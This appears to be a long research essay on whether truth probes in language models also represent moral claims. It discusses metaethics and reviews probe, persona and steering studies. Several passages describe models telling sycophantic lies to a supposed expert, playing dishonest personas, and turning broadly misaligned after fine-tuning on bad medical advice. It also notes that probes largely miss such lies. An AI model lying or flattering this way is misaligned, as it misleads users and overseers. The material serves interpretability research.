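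According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the moral standard of some person or group. "Eating meat is wrong" may be true by a Jain's standard and false by a cattle farmer's, so a dataset would need to record the standard along with the label. Recording the share of annotators who accept the claim wouldn't solve this. If 70% accept it, a relativist would still say it is true by some standards and false by others, not 70% true. Writing the standard into the sentence, as in "By Jain standards, eating meat is wrong", produces a descriptive claim that people of every metaethical position can label true.

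### How an expressivist can call moral claims true

Many current expressivists do use the word "true". They rely on minimalism, the view that calling a sentence true does no more than affirm it. Someone who says "Stealing is wrong" can then also say "It is true that stealing is wrong" without assuming that wrongness is a real property. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, calls this truth in a minimal sense rather than a more robust one. Simon Blackburn developed the best-known version of this approach, which he calls quasi-realism because it aims to justify talking like a realist without accepting realism.

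Minimalism removes most of the difference between how realists and quasi-realists would label moral claims. A realist and a quasi-realist who both oppose torture would label "Torturing for fun is wrong" true, although the realist would mean to record a supposed fact and the quasi-realist to affirm a moral attitude. Probes trained on their labels would be identical. Critics of quasi-realism make a related objection that if its supporters can say everything a realist says, it is unclear what the two sides still disagree about.

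Fractional labels are harder to explain for an expressivist than for a realist, who can read 0.7 as fairly confident belief in a moral fact. If a moral judgement is instead an attitude like a desire, it seems to vary only in strength and stability. The philosopher Michael Smith points out that moral judgements vary in three ways: how certain someone is, how important the matter seems, and how easily new information would change the judgement. For example, a person can be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong, but unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong or not wrong at all. If the attitude's strength corresponds to importance and its stability to resistance to change, it has no third feature that corresponds to certainty. An expressivist who wants to give "Eating meat is wrong" a target of 0.7 therefore has to explain what the number measures.

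### Moral claims inside "if" and "not"

The main objection to expressivism concerns sentences that contain moral claims without asserting them. Peter Geach, a philosopher, made the point in 1965 with an argument along these lines:

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, then so is making your little brother torment it.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. Therefore, making your little brother torment the cat is bad.

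The argument is valid only if "tormenting the cat is bad" means the same in both premises. An expressivist can say that the words express disapproval in the second premise. But someone can accept the conditional without disapproving of tormenting cats, so the words can't be expressing disapproval there. Philosophers call this the embedding problem, or the Frege–Geach problem.

The problem also arises outside "if" sentences. Schroeder (2008) argues in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that moral words behave like descriptive words in every construction, including questions, reports of what people hope or wonder, and mixed sentences such as "Stealing is wrong or grass is green". This is hard to explain if the two kinds of word have different kinds of meaning.

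Even "not" causes trouble. An expressivist has to say what it is to think that stealing is not wrong, and disapproval doesn't provide enough places to put the "not":

| Thought | Expressivist translation |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong | Jon disapproves of stealing |
| Jon doesn't think that stealing is wrong | Jon doesn't disapprove of stealing |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong | Jon disapproves of not stealing |
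| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong | ? |

A lack of disapproval won't fill the last row, because someone who has never considered stealing also lacks disapproval. Blackburn and others have added a separate attitude for this case and assumed that it conflicts with disapproval. Schroeder objects that they are assuming what they needed to explain, and that further constructions would require more attitudes, soon thousands of them.

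Conditionals raise similar difficulties. Blackburn once proposed that "If stealing is wrong, then murder is wrong" expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of stealing but not of murder. Anyone who accepts the conditional and disapproves of stealing must then disapprove of murder too, or hold a combination they disapprove of. But "It is wrong to disapprove of stealing and not disapprove of murder" would express the same attitude. That sentence and "Stealing is wrong" do not together logically imply "Murder is wrong", so the proposal counts some invalid arguments as valid.

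Moral claims are hard to exclude from true-or-false labelling because ordinary text mixes them with factual claims. Suppose a labeller marks "Stealing is wrong" as "neither". Under a common rule for three labels, an "or" sentence is true if either part is true, false if both parts are false, and neither otherwise. "Stealing is wrong or Paris is in France" is then labelled true, which seems acceptable. But "Stealing is wrong or stealing is not wrong" is labelled neither, although it looks trivially true.

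Supervaluation does better by counting a sentence as true if it is true under every consistent way of filling the gaps with "true" or "false". This makes the trivial truth true and keeps Geach's argument valid, since no way of filling the gaps makes both premises true and the conclusion false. But Geach's first premise is still neither true nor false, because one way of filling the gaps makes tormenting the cat bad and getting your brother to do it not bad. More fundamentally, filling a gap with "true" makes sense for a sentence that could have been true, such as "the patients improved", but early expressivists deny that "Tormenting the cat is bad" could be true.

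Moral claims can also support factual conclusions. Suppose Ann believes that George always does whatever is wrong, and then comes to think that hitting Sam is wrong. She can infer that George will hit Sam. If her moral judgement is only an attitude, a change in her feelings has given her a new belief about what George will do, which looks like wishful thinking. Philosophers still dispute whether expressivists' replies to this objection work.

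Minimalism does not solve the embedding problem by itself. It explains "It is true that stealing is wrong", but not what "stealing is wrong" contributes to a conditional or a question. Schroeder notes that one can state the whole problem without the word "true". Hybrid theories offer another solution, on which "Stealing is wrong" both describes stealing as having some property and expresses disapproval of that property. The descriptive part, which can be true or false, can then account for the sentence's role in logical arguments. Hybrid theories thus preserve the logic largely by treating moral claims as true or false again.

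The embedding problem doesn't refute expressivism, but it makes the label "neither" harder to apply than it first appears. Someone who labels simple moral sentences "neither" also needs a rule for labeling every sentence that contains one, such as "The thief knew that stealing was wrong."

### Labels under each position

A probe experiment can't show which of these positions is right, because it measures how a model represents claims, not whether those claims are true. Suppose a probe trained on facts about cities gives "Torturing for fun is wrong" the same high score as "The city of Paris is in France". A realist could say that the model has learned a moral truth. An error theorist could say that it has absorbed a common human mistake, much as the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents came to represent false claims as true. A relativist could say that the score reflects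 the standard most common in the training text, and an expressivist could say that the scores match because people affirm both sentences in the same way.

A probe's failure on moral claims would be no more decisive than its success, because a realist could answer that the model represents moral truth along another direction or has not learned it. Lu similarly argues that crediting a future AI system with moral reasoning would not settle whether moral statements can be true or false.

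Researchers therefore have to choose the labels before the experiment, on other grounds. The table shows what each position implies. Realism alone doesn't determine which moral claims are true, so the labels in the realist column are based on the usual verdict on torture, as are those in the column for expressivism with minimalism. The error-theory column uses "false", though some error theorists would prefer "neither".

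| Sentence | Realism | Error theory | Older expressivism | Expressivism with minimalism | Relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Massive voter fraud occurred in the 2020 election" | False | False | False | False | False |
| "The patients improved" (three of five did) | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| "Most people think that stealing is wrong" | True | True | True | True | True |
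| "Torturing for fun is wrong" | True | False | Neither | True | True by nearly every standard |
| "Torturing for fun is not wrong" | False | True | Neither | False | False by nearly every standard |
| "Eating meat is wrong" | True or false, but uncertain | False | Neither | Whichever the labeller affirms | True by some standards, false by others |
| "Stealing is wrong or Paris is in France" | True | True | Unsettled | True | True |

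## Does a probe trained on facts also sort moral statements?

A probe trained only on facts can rank acceptable actions above unacceptable ones, at least when nearly everyone agrees which are which. This doesn't establish that the model represents moral claims as true or false, because the same ranking could arise if factual truth and moral approval share a direction, or if the probe responds to the words that express the moral verdict.

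### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth and tested each probe on the other four. For each dataset, the table gives an item that counts as true.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
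| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" |

The ethical dataset has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark of moral judgements. The other datasets have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true statements, then made false versions by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information.

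The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's reply. Within each kind of truth, the AUROC on held-out items was above 0.95. The probes also transferred well among all five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. The researchers chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred between these same datasets, so the results may be slightly inflated.

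Gemini made the false statements by negating some of the true claims it started with, so "not" appears mostly in false statements. A probe could therefore transfer to some extent among the four generated datasets by detecting negation instead of truth. Garg's word-based classifier would show how much of the transfer this explains.

### Lies that the probes missed

The same probes did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two datasets of lies.

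One dataset covers sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. If the model first chose A but switched to D when the expert preferred D, they counted the second reply as a lie. For the honest comparison, they used a reply of A when the same expert preferred A.

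A model that changes its answer after hearing from an expert may have been persuaded, in which case its new answer, D, isn't a lie. Llama 3.3 70B switched on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it had been confident in its original answer, a pattern that persuasion would also produce. Some of the probes' apparent failures may therefore be correct readings, because the model had come to represent D as true.

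In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then break the user's expectation, so the researchers label them as lies and label false statements as honest. With these reversed labels, a probe that tracked factual truth regardless of the prompt would have an AUROC near 0. The actual AUROC was 0.55, close to chance, so the probes tracked neither factual truth nor the reversed labels.

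The researchers also trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which probes trained on one domain fail to find. But a direction can work in every domain without corresponding to any shared feature. Suppose true and false facts have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while true and false moral verdicts have activations (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with weights (1, 0) separates only the facts, and one with weights (0, 1) separates only the verdicts. A probe with weights (1, 1) separates both perfectly, even though the two kinds of statement share no feature that marks truth.

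The transfer from facts to ethics is better evidence that the two share something, because those probes were trained without ethical examples. The combined probe also can't be tracking factual truth alone, because it has to give a true statement a high score after an ordinary prompt and a low score after the prompt about a dishonest person.

Post-training seems to contribute to the probes' failure on sycophantic lies. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base model from Llama 3.3 70B's family and 0.62 in the chat model. In the Qwen models, a similar gap appeared only with stronger regularisation.

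### When perpendicular probes agree

The probes that transferred well often pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Ying and colleagues explain this with a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary:

weighted cosine = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first number varies far more than the second and both probes give it the same weight.

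Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations in this experiment have 8,192 dimensions, but most of their variation lies along fewer than 200 directions. The perpendicular truth directions that *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports therefore don't by themselves show that a model represents truth separately for each task.

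The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on ethics ranks ethical items almost perfectly, and a probe trained on facts gives them similar scores, the fact probe must rank them well too. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the test domain, and therefore labels from that domain. Researchers can use it to explain why a fact probe works on labelled moral statements, but not to predict whether it will work on a kind of moral statement that nobody has labelled.

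### Removing the shared directions

If a model represented facts and ethics along exactly the same direction, removing that direction from the activations would make both unreadable to a linear probe. Ying and colleagues tested this by erasing the information that lets a linear probe separate true from false in one domain, then training new probes on what remained.

Probe performance in the erased domain fell to chance. Probes for the other domains remained near-perfect on their own data, but many no longer transferred to some of the domains where they had worked before. A probe could therefore read the ethical labels without the information that separates true from false empirical statements, even though probes for the two transfer to each other. The researchers conclude that different kinds of truth use overlapping sets of directions. In a model they fitted to these results, most directions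 were shared by three to six domains. For example, ethical, definitional and logical truth shared one group of directions.

They also looked for general and domain-specific directions. To find general ones, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on lies about insider trading. After removing the directions shared by several domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes still worked in their own domain but were near chance elsewhere. A domain-specific direction could represent a special kind of truth or a quirk of how that dataset was written.

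Steering gave a different ranking of these directions. The researchers added them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer)

The average change was +0.05 for domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general ones, so the ratio between the two probabilities rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. They also suggest that the general direction is only a combination of specific ones, like (1, 1) in the earlier example. Both effects are small compared with those Marks and Tegmark found when they steered judgements about Spanish words. The test questions were all factual, so the experiment doesn't show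 whether any of these directions affects moral judgements.

### What the ethical labels mean

"I told the jury the correct information" is literally true if the speaker did so, whether or not doing so was right. In the dataset, it counts as an ethical truth because people generally consider the action acceptable. The sentence contains no "ought", "right" or "wrong". It also mentions correct information, so a probe might respond to the honesty it describes.

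Ying and colleagues put the action in the user's message and the moral verdict in the assistant's reply, which was either "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong." They read the activations over the reply. They don't explain how they matched replies to actions, and the meaning of the transfer result depends on that matching.

If each action were paired only with the verdict that fits it, the verdict's wording would reveal the label, since every acceptable action would be followed by "not wrong". A fact probe could then succeed by giving "This is wrong" a low score. It might do so because "wrong" also means "incorrect", which has nothing to do with ethics.

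If each action were instead paired with both verdicts in turn, and the label recorded whether the verdict was right, neither the action nor the verdict alone would determine the label. If a probe trained on facts could then sort these statements, that would mean the model represents right moral verdicts somewhat as it represents true statements. The table compares the explanations.

| Action | Reply | Score if the probe tracks a fitting verdict | Score if it tracks approval of the action | Score if it tracks the reply's wording |
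|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling a jury the truth | "This is not wrong." | High | High | High |
| Telling a jury the truth | "This is wrong." | Low | High | Low |
| Lying to a jury | "This is wrong." | High | Low | Low |
| Lying to a jury | "This is not wrong." | Low | Low | High |

Testing all four combinations would distinguish these explanations. But even if the probe gave every fitting verdict a high score, it could be tracking either truth or the reply people expect. Von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test raised the same problem for factual answers.

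Several other controls would help:

- **Unpleasant truths and pleasant falsehoods.** "Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people" is true, and "Nobody died in the First World War" is false. If a probe ranks the second higher, it is tracking something like pleasantness.
- **Reports of moral opinions.** "Many people once thought that slavery was acceptable" is a true description of a view that most people now reject. A probe for truth should score it highly, whereas a probe for approval might not.
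- **Explicit moral claims.** "Witnesses ought to tell juries the truth" states a norm instead of reporting an action. Adding "not" to these claims would show whether the score reverses with the meaning.
- **Approval outside morality.** A neat garden and a well-made chair are good without being morally good. If a fact probe also ranks descriptions of them above descriptions of messy gardens and broken chairs, its success on ethics needs no moral explanation.

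### A shared axis for "true" and "good"

Some direct evidence suggests that models combine truth with approval. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) derived an axis from a model's value judgements alone and found that it almost perfectly matched a separate axis for true and false statements, and closely matched one for positive and negative words. The paper calls it the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both how good something is and whether the model agrees with it.

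This makes the approval explanation more plausible, but the model was making a judgement in these tasks, so a shared axis could partly reflect the favourable or unfavourable answer it was about to give. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also found that asking a model for a judgement changed its truth directions, so the axis may be less unified when a model only reads a statement.

Models may also mix moral approval with other kinds of approval. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate the morality of actions and the grammaticality of sentences, both from −10 to 10, and also compared moral with economic value. It reports that some models conflate moral, grammatical and economic value. If a moral dataset describes unacceptable actions less fluently than acceptable ones, a probe could therefore respond to fluency as well as morality.

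### Probes trained on moral text

Another approach is to train probes directly on moral material. Much of this work uses Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used six of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

For each concern, an AI model wrote 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. The probes were nearly perfect in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, but they separate moral sentences from neutral ones, not right from wrong. For example, a fairness probe can detect that a sentence is about fairness, but not whether anyone acted fairly.

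The six moral probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they were distinct but had something in common. Six non-moral probes, for features such as tense, sentiment and grammaticality, averaged 0.013 when each had its own matched neutral sentences, as the moral probes did. When the non-moral probes all shared one set of neutral sentences instead, their average rose to 0.53. Probes can therefore look related because they share a comparison group, and the matched pairs were needed to rule this out.

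The results were similar in a 7-billion-parameter model and in a model built from many specialised subnetworks. All three models were base models, so the common component doesn't depend on post-training. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it appeared within the first 5,000 training steps. The component may represent emotion rather than morality, because moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study lacks the control that would separate the two. That control would be a set of probes for different kinds of emotional but non-moral text, each with matched neutral sentences.

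### Directions transfer, thresholds don't

Reblitz-Richardson also applied the probes to short stories about moral dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. For every concern, the moral text scored higher than its neutral partner in more than 95% of pairs. With the thresholds learned from plain sentences, the probes for care and fairness worked well, but those for authority and loyalty were close to chance. Using the larger model didn't fix them.

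Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that the change of style shifts the scores. Suppose a threshold of 0 separates moral from neutral sentences in the training style. If a moral story scores 8 and its neutral partner scores 5, the probe ranks them correctly but classifies both as moral.

Choosing a new threshold may not be enough to classify the texts correctly. Comparing matched texts is easier than ranking all of them together, because it cancels out anything that affects both texts equally, such as their topic. If the text that should score higher gets 8 against 5 in one pair and 2 against −1 in another, both pairs are in the right order, but no threshold separates 8 and 2 from 5 and −1. The result on pairs shows that the directions carry over, but not that a single threshold can classify the texts reliably.

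Naturally written text makes the task harder still. Yu, Yi and colleagues studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). They built difference-in-means directions for five moral concerns from about 200 scenarios each, using violations of social convention as one of the comparisons. Then they projected Reddit posts, which people had labelled by moral concern, onto these directions.

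For the seven base models, the scores of one group would have to move by an average of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations to match those of the other at the best layer. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with equal spread, these distances would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.69. Moral concerns are therefore detectable in ordinary posts, but far less clearly than in sentences written for an experiment.

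In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moral posts scored below the baseline for social conventions in 33% of layers, although the directions should make them score above it. Post-training reduced this to 4% of layers. The effect of post-training on the distance between the groups varied by model. It made care easier to detect in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five concerns harder to detect in Qwen2.5 7B.

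When Yu and colleagues added one of these directions to a model's activations, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire also shifted, roughly in proportion to the amount added, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern. This is evidence that models use representations of moral concerns, but it doesn't show whether they treat particular moral claims as true.

### One moral direction or several?

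A probe that detected only a general sense of good and bad should transfer between different kinds of moral question. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan tested this in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), using all five parts of ETHICS and six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The parts cover commonsense morality, justice, virtue, deontology (judging actions by rules and duties) and utilitarianism (judging them by their consequences).

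In Llama 3.3 70B, probes tested on the part of the benchmark they were trained on reached accuracies of up to about 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. Their accuracy on other parts varied. Probes trained on deontology worked to some extent on virtue, but probes trained on commonsense morality were near chance on justice. Ying and colleagues used the same model and took their ethical items from the commonsense part, so their result may not extend to other kinds of moral questions.

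Xu and colleagues argue that the uneven transfer rules out a single moral dimension. Their follow-up checks weaken this argument, because the probes partly relied on how each part of the benchmark phrases its questions. A probe that learned a general moral signal along with one part's phrasing could still fail on another part. Xu and colleagues also found that the model's answers varied more across repeated attempts when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed about a scenario, but difficult scenarios could cause both the disagreement and the variation.

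*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reaches a position between one moral direction and several separate ones. Across 13 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems, it found that the moral signals affecting the models' outputs lie in a small shared subspace (a set of directions and their combinations), which it calls an endorsement subspace. Each system has its own direction, but intervening with one system's direction can partly reproduce the effect of intervening with another's. The subspace exists in base models, and later training on example responses changes it more than training on preferences does.

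These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, because two directions can affect a model's output in similar ways even if a probe trained on one classifies poorly along the other. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) reports a similar partial overlap between languages, with probes trained on English and Chinese moral text revealing related but distinct representations in the middle layers.

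An endorsement subspace fits the approval explanation of transfer from facts to ethics, since it could represent endorsement of both true statements and good actions. To test this, researchers would need to remove the subspace and check whether fact probes still rank the ethical items correctly. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth at a time, but erasing ethical truth would remove whatever separates the ethical labels, including any difference in wording.

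### Harmful and safe statements

Probes trained without labels also separate some value-laden statements, though less reliably. Sadiekh and colleagues applied contrast-consistent search to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset has 622 pairs of harmful and safe statements, some differing by a negation and some by a rewording, and another has 625 pairs that differ only by negation.

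Accuracy was measured separately for each layer of each model. It reached 75% in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models generally separated the statements better.

The researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to check that the probes used the word's meaning. "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence alone barely helps predict the label. In the larger models, the replacement changed the two consistency measures by an average of 0.27 and 0.32, while the two original datasets differed by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probes therefore depended more on negation than on the style of the pairs.

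One of these measures, the contradiction index, uses the "Yes" and "No" versions of each statement to check whether a probe accepts or rejects both statements in a pair:

index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If a probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful statement 0.11 with "Yes" and 0.89 with "No", the index is 0.17. If it gives 0.5 to everything, the index is 0.5. For the larger models, the median index among results with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41. Even when the probes usually put the safe statement on the right side of the threshold, their outputs were often closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1.

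The labels also combine several properties. "Black people are inferior" is harmful, false as a claim about people's abilities, and offensive as a claim about their worth. A probe that ranks it below its negation could be detecting falsehood, offensiveness or moral disapproval. To separate these, researchers would need to test harmful truths, such as accurate instructions for making a poison, and harmless falsehoods, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

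## Whose verdict does a probe give on a contested claim?

Researchers can check whether a probe's verdict on a disputed moral claim stays the same when the model plays a different character, even without an agreed answer to the claim. Kozlowski and colleagues found that it often doesn't. The same probes' typical verdicts on disputed actions reversed depending on whether a one-sentence instruction told the model to take a liberal or a conservative perspective.

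### Liberal and conservative personas

A persona is a character assigned to a model in its prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and built three classifiers for truth and three for moral acceptability. In each set, one was an ordinary linear probe, one used the features of a sparse autoencoder, and one used the model's representations of hand-picked words. They trained all six on uncontroversial items without a persona and then left them unchanged.

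On held-out uncontroversial items without a persona, the truth classifiers were 94% to 99% accurate and the moral classifiers were about 99% accurate. Accuracy stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder truth classifier's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

**Disputed factual claims.** When the model had no persona, the classifiers labelled most of the 180 liberal claims true. The linear probe's median output for these claims was 86%, rising to 98% under the liberal persona and falling well below 50% under the conservative one. The other two classifiers' medians also fell well below 50% under the conservative persona. The personas had the opposite effect on the 180 conservative claims, but many were still labelled false under the conservative persona. The model's answers followed a similar pattern. For example, it rarely denied climate change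 even when playing a conservative.

Without a persona, the classifiers labelled nearly all of the 150 liberal stances on disputed actions as acceptable, so the liberal persona could hardly raise their scores. The conservative stances showed the clearest reversal. Their median probability of "acceptable" was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona, depending on the classifier, and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

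A general effect of adding a prompt can't explain these results, because it would push liberal and conservative claims in the same direction, whereas switching personas lowered one group and raised the other. Kozlowski and colleagues also found the pattern in other models when they repeated the test with the linear and word-based classifiers on eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between personas was near zero in early layers and emerged 40% to 50% of the way through the layers. Only one statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction from the pattern, for conservative factual claims in the smallest model.

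A persona prompt contains no evidence about the climate or an election, so adding one should not change the output of a probe that measures truth. If the probe's verdict on a factual claim flips, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A moral realist would say the same about a flipped verdict on an action, but a relativist could accept both verdicts as correct, each by its own standard.

The liberal lean without a persona is also ambiguous for factual claims. Some of these disputes have well-supported answers, so a probe that tracked the facts perfectly would favour whichever side had more true claims in the dataset.

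### Historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found a much smaller effect in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. They compared claims that were widely believed in the character's time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false by modern standards.

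The prompts got the model to identify itself as the character every time. The table shows how they changed the average score of a truth probe trained without a persona.

| Claims | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 |
| True today and accepted at the time | −1.61 |
| False today and rejected at the time | −1.88 |
| False today but believed at the time | −0.91 |

Every group's score fell, but scores fell least for falsehoods that the character would have believed. This held for all 15 characters. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the effect as a small selective shift and conclude that prompting changes a model's output but barely changes what it represents as true.

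The persona did, however, remove nearly half of the gap between accepted truths and believed falsehoods. Without a persona, these groups scored about 0.41 and −1.10, a gap of 1.51. The persona narrowed it by 1.61 − 0.91 = 0.70, so the truths still scored higher on average.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate believed from rejected falsehoods, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). They take this to show that what a character would endorse and what is true are different properties inside the model. But Ying and colleagues showed that perpendicular probes can still agree, so the cosine alone is weak evidence. The truth probe's scores are more informative. When the model had no persona, the probe gave believed and rejected falsehoods nearly the same average score, −1.10 and −0.97.

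The two studies had similar results on settled matters, since the political personas also left accuracy on ordinary facts mostly intact. But they tested different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues told the AI model that wrote their statements to leave out anything still debatable, along with religious and aesthetic claims, so their results can't show how a probe handles claims about abortion or gun ownership.

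Von Klinski and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model would have made the false statements itself, because Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing the statements in the model's own reply didn't significantly change their results.

### Speaker, belief or geometry?

There are at least three ways to explain why a fixed probe gives different verdicts under different personas:

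- **The speaker's commitment.** The probe partly detects whether the character who is speaking accepts the claim.
- **The model's own view.** The persona changes what the model itself treats as true.
- **The geometry.** The model's view stays the same, but the persona changes how the activations represent it, so the old direction no longer reads it correctly.

An invented example shows how the first explanation could account for both studies. Suppose one number in an activation records the model's own view of a claim and another records the speaker's. On uncontroversial training statements, both numbers are 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. A difference-in-means probe then gives them equal weight, so its score is proportional to their sum.

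| Claim | Persona | Model's view | Speaker's view | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truth | Either political persona | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Disputed liberal claim | Liberal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Disputed liberal claim | Conservative | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| Falsehood believed in Darwin's time | Darwin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falsehood rejected in Darwin's time | Darwin | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Truth rejected in Darwin's time | Darwin | 1 | −1 | 0 |

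The probe's verdict on a disputed claim follows the speaker's view because the model's own view is weak. When a persona believes a settled falsehood, its view conflicts with the model's, so the claim scores higher than other falsehoods but lower than ordinary truths. Without a persona, the speaker is the usual assistant, which rejects both kinds of falsehood, so they score about the same, as Sturgeon and colleagues found. Their perpendicular direction therefore doesn't rule out this explanation. If they trained it without a persona, as the similar scores suggest, it may detect which claims people once believed rather than what the current speaker believes.

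The last row of the table fits the data less well. If that row were right, truths rejected in the character's time should lose more than truths accepted then. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups under prompting, though they had not matched them by topic.

The strongest evidence for the speaker explanation comes from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a factuality probe on Gemma 3 27B with basic yes/no questions, including examples from a game in which the model gives opposite answers, so that the probe couldn't just learn which answer the model was expected to give. They then inserted a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), the answer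 the probe scored higher switched back and forth as the model took each side.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play over a change of belief as the explanation for the shifts in scores. A lasting change of view would not reverse with every turn. Reading about a topic also had less effect than playing a part. The scores moved much less after a story about a conscious language model than after a conversation in which the model itself claimed to be conscious. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same throughout the conversations.

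*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that predicting text sometimes leads a model to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it, which may be why a model represents a speaker's views.

A change in the model's own view should also make it defend the claim and reason from it. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having the model assert a falsehood and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They separately asked questions whose answers depended on the falsehood. The table gives results for three kinds of fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B.

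| Fine-tuning | Defends the falsehood | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in a historical character's voice | 14% | 35% |
| A fuller method that also trains the character's worldview | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

Models fine-tuned to speak like a character usually backed down, often while staying in character. Models trained on bad medical advice, which made them misbehave well beyond medicine, usually did not. But these models defended all kinds of false claims, including ones unrelated to their training, so part of the effect may be a general tendency not to back down.

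The probe results were similar. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, speaking like a character raised the scores of the relevant falsehoods by only 0.05. Training on bad medical advice raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model treats as true, but playing a character usually doesn't.

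Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) complicate this conclusion in *PersonaScope: Measuring How Deeply LLMs Adopt Personas*. They report that a two-sentence prompt can produce a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning does in models that readily take on personas, including Llama 3.3 70B.

The geometry explanation also has direct support. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how 33 conceptual axes, such as good–bad and safe–unsafe, line up with each other under each persona. They also trained simple word models from scratch on about 69 million tokens of either liberal or conservative text. The differences between the two personas in Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.67 with those between the word models. A persona prompt thus makes the relations between concepts more like those in that side's writing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* likewise found that models encode traits such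 as assertiveness differently under different personas.

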